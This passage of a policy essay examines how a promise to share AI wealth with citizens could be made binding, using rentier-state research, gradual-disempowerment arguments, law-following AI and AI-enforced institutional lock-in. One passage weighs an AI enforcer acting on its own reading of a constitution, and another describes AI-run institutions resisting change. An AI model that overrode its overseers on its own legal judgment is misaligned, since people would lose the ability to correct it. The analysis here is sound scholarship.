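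This argument supports fixed rules for choosing the fund's trustees and publishing its accounts. It gives much less support to a 5 per cent payout, which is a policy rather than a procedure. Kis adds that even reasonable people may bind themselves to a procedure that is more likely than the alternatives to produce good decisions. Alaska gives this some support, since its legislators have paid larger dividends in election years, which residents' needs do not easily explain. But they also used dividend money to fund schools, which many voters wanted.

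The content of the rule therefore matters. Hohnerlein, in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, finds it easier to justify entrenching the democratic process and respect for individuals than entrenching economic policy. Entrenching a basic income that people need to take part in politics could be easier to justify on these grounds, and the OECD chapter reports a similar argument about material security. A fixed fraction of stock market value, paid to rich and poor alike, is much closer to economic policy.

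One strong reply supports even the larger share. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues argue that failing to act on climate change may bind later generations more severely than a constitutional rule would. Similarly, if private owners held nearly all AI wealth for thirty years, a later majority that wanted a public share might find it very hard to get one.

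A way to suspend or end the clause could meet part of the democratic objection. Canada's legislatures can temporarily override some constitutional rights if they say so openly. An AI clause could let three fifths of each house divert part of the dividend for one year, if they stated the cost to each resident when they voted. Jefferson's expiry date could be replaced by a referendum every twenty years, with the clause continuing unless voters ended it. If the clause instead lapsed without a vote, a hostile government could end it by doing nothing.

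### Promises outside the constitution

The legal scholar Oren Perez observes in Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022) that a constitutional amendment needs political support that is hard to get and still doesn't fully protect a promise. He looks for ways to bind governments without amending the constitution. Britain and New Zealand, for example, have independent climate bodies that monitor the government and report to parliament. Parliament could abolish them or cut their budgets, but that would hurt the government politically because the public respects them.

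**Independent trustees** could protect an AI fund in the same way. The Sanders bill already bars its commissioners from owning shares in AI companies, from having worked for one in the two years before their appointment, and from working for one for five years afterwards. These rules protect the fund from the companies more than from Congress. Trustees would be harder to override if they held legal title to the shares on behalf of named citizens, who could then sue over their property. They would be stronger still if they could pay dividends without waiting for an appropriation, but Congress could repeal that power if it came from an ordinary law.

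**Treaties** bring in judges whom a government cannot replace, as Hungary found when the European Court of Human Rights ruled against its tax on severance pay. But a state can leave the European Convention on Human Rights with six months' notice, and in American courts a later Act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty. A treaty would matter most to people in countries without large AI companies, who have no vote in the United States or China and no other legal claim on the money. It would need the consent of the governments that would have to share, though.

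**Contracts with companies** could be signed before AI produces enormous profits. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The best time to ask is while such profits are unlikely, because a company then gives up little by signing. But the contract binds only the company, so the government could still tax the money on its way to citizens. The promised payments could also be cut in bankruptcy, as Detroit's pensions were.

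The government could also sign a contract. Congress can break a contract, but the courts may then award damages, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in 1996 after Congress withdrew accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks. Damages would cancel the gain from taking the $100 billion, but only if somebody had the right to sue. If only the AI companies had signed, citizens might have to hope that the companies would sue.

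The Verfassungsblog article also considers commitments written into software that nobody can alter. Such a program could send out dividends automatically, but the law would still determine who owned the shares and which bank accounts could receive the money. It would also keep paying after a crash, when the trustees would most need to stop the payments.

Perez gives a more everyday example of a mayor of Providence, Rhode Island, who promoted speed bumps around the city. A successor could change a speed limit with a signature but would have to send out a crew to remove the bumps. Putting AI shares into 340 million personal accounts would be similar, because Congress would have to take the shares back out.

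## Would the promise hold if citizens' labour mattered less?

A Congress that wanted to take back the AI shares in 340 million accounts would face owners who do most of the country's work and pay most of its taxes. The governments in the earlier cases similarly depended on their citizens. If AI did most of the work, the same clause might protect people less.

The test B > p × L shows how the promise could fail. In the first example, where B was 40, p was 0.5 and L was 100, the government paid. Suppose that 40 of that 100 came from strikes and lost taxes, 40 from lost votes and 20 from higher borrowing costs. If AI can replace strikers and the government no longer relies on wage taxes, L falls to 60. If software has also replaced the officials who might have leaked the plan or refused to carry it out, p may fall to 0.3. The expected loss is then 18, so the government breaks its promise even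 though B is still 40.

### Why a government needs its citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies look after people who bring in money or who can threaten their hold on power. A state that taxes wages gains from good schools, because educated workers earn more. Taxes on employment made up about 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in Britain, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* If most income went to AI companies, a government could live on corporate taxes, and schools would add little to its revenue.

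The change would also raise B. If income from work halved, American governments would lose about a third of their revenue, and an AI fund would be the obvious place to find the money. Alaska's legislators turned to the dividend for money when the oil price fell.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that a state also needs soldiers, police and clerks, who are citizens themselves and sometimes refuse orders. An AI system would not refuse unless somebody built it to. In this account, ministries and companies hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and citizens lose influence as a side effect, even if nobody plans to seize power.

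Military technology has shifted power before, as in an example Drago and Laine take from the political scientists McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated. Iron later let states arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell. Cheap autonomous drones might shift power back towards a few people.

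That leaves the vote, which does not depend on having a job. But in Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites in nineteenth-century Britain extended the vote because they feared revolution. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, estimates how long such a fear lasts. In this model people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and they gradually get used to being poorer. The period in which enough of them would join a revolt lasts about

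$$k^* \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where Δ is the size of the fall, ε is the smallest fall that would still bring people out, and γ is the speed at which they get used to it. Using speeds from research on happiness, Ova arrives at four to nine years. If that is right, people who lose their jobs to AI could frighten a government for less than a decade, and a clause they won in that time would have to survive without the fear that produced it.

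Ova also assumes that elites redistribute only as much as they must to prevent a revolt. Figures in the same paper make this hard to believe. In 2019 the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all incomes are equal to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.505 in the United States and 0.512 in Finland before taxes and benefits. Afterwards it was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. Finland's greater redistribution is unlikely to come from a greater threat of revolt. Parties, unions and long habit are more likely causes, and they might last even if the threat of revolt faded.

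Courts cannot replace the bargaining power that citizens would lose if their labour mattered less, because judges depend on officials and the public to carry out their rulings. So on the pessimistic view, a constitutional promise to share AI wealth would become harder to enforce just when governments had the most to gain by breaking it.

How much of this happens depends on whether AI can do all essential work or only part of it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, write a country's output as

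$$Y = F(K, G(H, AI))$$

where K is physical capital, including chips and robots, H is human thinking, and AI is the software that can assist or replace it. If some essential tasks still need a person, workers move into those tasks and are scarce there, so in the long run they keep a stable share of income. They would still have work to withhold. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero and almost all income goes to the owners of machines. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues without interruption. A long pause at partial automation would leave citizens with bargaining power and with time to build other protections.

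### What oil money does to governments

Some governments already live on money that few of their citizens help to earn. Political scientists call them rentier states. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its state revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine, who expect AI to have a similar effect on governments.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently such states can treat people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of the two by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned a little over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources, and each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

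Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the danger each ruler faced. Oman's sultan took power during a rebellion in the south and spent heavily on public services. In the test's terms, the two rulers had a similar B but a very different L. Drago and Laine doubt that citizens could rely on a ruler's fear of rebellion in future. A ruler who pays out of fear may return to repression when the fear passes, and AI surveillance would help a state find rebels before they became dangerous.

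Researchers comparing many countries have mostly tested whether oil makes a state less democratic. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy worldwide, though the strength of the association varies a lot by region and institutions.

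Oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil, so Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this might be true before the 1970s, but that there has been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. During the 1970s, governments in developing countries took control of oil income that foreign companies used to keep.

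Lall filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and reached the same conclusion as Andersen and Ross. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found that oil had no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of political freedom. The dispute is still open, and much of it is about whether dictatorships become democratic rather than whether a democracy keeps a promise.

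Masi and Ricciuti come closer to that question in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, which compares 12 countries with weighted averages of similar countries that had no oil shock. In most cases democracy suffered in the long run, but India and Colombia, which were already fairly democratic, showed no significant change. Norway also fits this pattern, as it was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil.

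Norway is the best evidence that a country like the United States could handle AI wealth, but its government gets only about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and still needs Norwegians to work and pay tax. Qatar depends less on its citizens' labour, since foreigners do most of the work and citizens still receive generous benefits. However, it has few citizens, and they cannot vote the ruler out. There has not yet been a democracy in which almost nobody's work was worth much.

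If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became harmful once governments controlled the money. That is a reason to be wary of schemes like the Sanders bill, which would give the state half of a very profitable industry, and a reason to favour giving shares to citizens directly.

### People the state already supports

Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic argument may be too fatalistic. They point out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. They explain this as a kind of mutual enforcement. When one rich person cheats on taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts and officials who make that person pay. Each keeps paying because the rest would do the same to anyone who stopped. This arrangement does not require the recipients' labour to be valuable.

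Support for pensioners is a good counterexample to the claim that states support only productive people, but it is less convincing as a forecast, because pensioners have advantages that a population without work might not have. Most of them worked and paid contributions, and younger workers vote for pensions that they expect to draw themselves. Brazil is a stronger example. In 2019 its Congress refused to cut a benefit that poor elderly people receive whether or not they ever paid contributions. Still, that benefit is a modest part of the budget, and most Brazilian voters have other income. If most people in a country lived on the AI dividend, they would depend on a much smaller group of owners agreeing to pay for them.

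Growth would make a fixed minimum income more affordable. Paying 340 million people $12,000 a year costs about $4.1 trillion, nearly 14 per cent of an American economy of $30 trillion. If AI made the economy ten times larger and prices stayed the same, the same payment would cost 1.4 per cent. A government would then gain little, relative to its income, by cancelling it. A promised share of the economy would not become more affordable, because the payment would grow with the economy.

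Drago and Laine expect governments to want the money however rich they become, because neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit. A state that spent its AI taxes on a basic income might fall behind a rival that spent its own on more AI. Governments sometimes withhold money they could easily spare, as Kenya's Treasury did.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, disputes that people in general would lose economic power. It argues that even if wages disappeared, income from capital would still go to human owners, and governments could impose a tax of more than 50 per cent on any income that AI systems earned. The more likely danger, it argues, is that power ends up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. That would be almost as bad for a public share of AI wealth, because the promise is supposed to bind those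 same people.

The same reply suggests that much of the problem can wait, since gradual change gives people time to understand and respond. Alaskans have had ten years to respond to their reduced dividend and still lack the two-thirds majorities they need. Slow losses can be harder to reverse than sudden ones, particularly if the people affected lose influence at the same time.

### Giving people something to withhold

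Trammell and Ho link the growth of democracy after the Industrial Revolution partly to strikes. Factories brought workers together in cities and employers needed them to be literate, so large groups could stop work if they were refused a political voice. Citizens who owned the machines might be able to do something similar.

The most extreme version Trammell and Ho describe would give each citizen legal ownership of some equipment and a device that could switch it off. If citizens' devices controlled half of a country's data centres and a third of the owners used them, a sixth of its computing capacity would stop. The loss L would then no longer depend on anyone's work. Trammell and Ho say the idea sounds cartoonish and warn that building such switches into critical infrastructure badly would carry immense risks. A government could also disable the devices before it announced a cut, or a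 foreign attacker could trigger them.

Ordinary shares give less power but carry fewer dangers. Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out shares when it could pay cash and let people buy them. One answer is that people who trust the next payment to arrive may never save. Another is that each citizen's shares would also make their neighbours safer, because a few people who owned most of the autonomous machines might be able to dominate everyone else.

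Growiec and colleagues compare universal basic capital with a basic income funded by a tax on capital. In their model, the two can produce the same after-tax incomes if the basic income rises with total capital income. But under the tax, owners keep the capital and have reasons to move it abroad, understate its value, and lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than their profits. With basic capital, payments rise automatically with profits, so lobbyists have no formula to weaken. The model works only if people cannot sell or accumulate these holdings, the kind of restriction that weakened savers' claims to their pension accounts.

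### AI that enforces the promise

AI could also make promises easier to enforce. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse orders to break the law. They are particularly concerned about AI agents working for governments, because these agents could otherwise carry out illegal orders that human officials might resist.

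If an agent of this kind ran the dividend payments, it would keep making them even if a minister told it to skip a month. If police systems followed the law too, a government could not use them to break up a lawful protest about missed payments. Both would raise p, and they would partly restore the check that a state loses when software replaces officials who might refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

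An AI agent that followed the law would stop illegal breaches of the promise but not legal ones. Alaska's governor cut the dividend with a veto that the state's highest court upheld, so such an agent would have paid the smaller sum. If a government captured the constitutional court, an agent that always obeyed the court would enforce the captured court's rulings, while one that acted on its own reading of the constitution would have a power that no voter gave it. The government might also replace the agent with an obedient one, unless the law made that difficult and somebody outside the government could check which system was running.

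In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman think that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer, if it had enough power to defend itself. Institutions usually drift from their original goals because their founders die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An institution run by advanced AI could keep exact copies of its original goals, compare its working systems with those copies, and reset any system that had changed.

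An AI trustee could keep a promise to share wealth for far longer than any constitution has lasted, even if the promise was badly drafted. Suppose the clause fixed the dividend at $1,000 and the drafters forgot to link it to prices. With inflation of 3 per cent a year, the payment would buy about $52 worth of goods at the original prices after a century, and the trustee would still pay exactly $1,000. It would also go on enforcing a rule that excluded some group of residents, who could not hope for later officials to apply the rule more kindly.

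A trustee that applied the drafters' intentions instead of their exact words could correct the inflation mistake, but it would also enforce their prejudices. Voters could keep a power to revise the clause, but a hostile majority could then use it too. Jefferson and Madison argued about the same choice, but an enforcer that never tires or dies makes a mistake much more harmful.

Drago and Laine accept that AI might eventually help people coordinate and hold institutions to their word, but they expect AI to replace labour before such tools are ready. Citizens would have to negotiate the rules for AI enforcement after losing much of their bargaining power. For that reason, Drago and Laine don't think institutional reforms will be stable by themselves, and they also want technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

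### Countries that cannot tax the AI companies

Most countries have no leading AI company. Their governments could write a share of AI wealth into the constitution, but most of the money would belong to companies abroad. Kenyans and Colombians have almost no way to punish those companies' home governments, so the test B > p × L hardly applies to those governments. Even if the $350 billion that Sanders hopes to distribute were divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each person would get only about $43 a year.

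In the model by Growiec and colleagues, part of the income from machines and AI flows to foreign owners. This can make a country look more equal, since fewer of its residents grow rich from AI, but it also makes the country poorer. A constitutional share would then apply only to the income that stayed in the country.

A country could tax sales of AI services to its residents. Suppose a country of 50 million people spends $10 billion a year on foreign AI. A 20 per cent tax would bring in at most $2 billion, or $40 a person, and the companies would probably pass some of it on through higher prices, so residents would partly pay for their own dividend. Growiec and colleagues also expect the revenue from such a tax to shrink. As AI software becomes abundant, most of the income goes to the owners of the scarcer chips and robots that run it, and that hardware may be in another country.

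Taxes on things that cannot move, such as land, are harder to avoid. Electricity use is also easy to measure, but taxes on land and electricity bring in more where the data centres are. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal by Garman to base each company's contribution to a country's public fund on its sales there, wherever its headquarters are. India or the European Union could probably insist on this because their markets are so large, but a company might stop selling in a small country that tried.

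Taxing capital in one country alone is also costly. Dorrell reports that researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated that a 15 per cent tax on capital income in Britain would reduce households' total income by more than twice the revenue it raised. Growiec and colleagues therefore think that both basic income and basic capital would work better if countries agreed on them together. They also describe a more far-reaching scenario from Larsen and colleagues, in which countries jointly cap the production of chips and robots, sell permits to companies, and pay out the revenue as a citizen's dividend. People in countries that don't make chips or robots would benefit only if the agreement gave them a share.

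A government can get a share of foreign companies' profits without anyone's consent by buying their shares, as Norway's oil fund does around the world. But Norway had oil revenue to invest. To pay each of about 55 million Kenyans $100 a year from a fund that paid out 5 per cent annually, Kenya would need to invest $110 billion, most of what its economy produces in a year.
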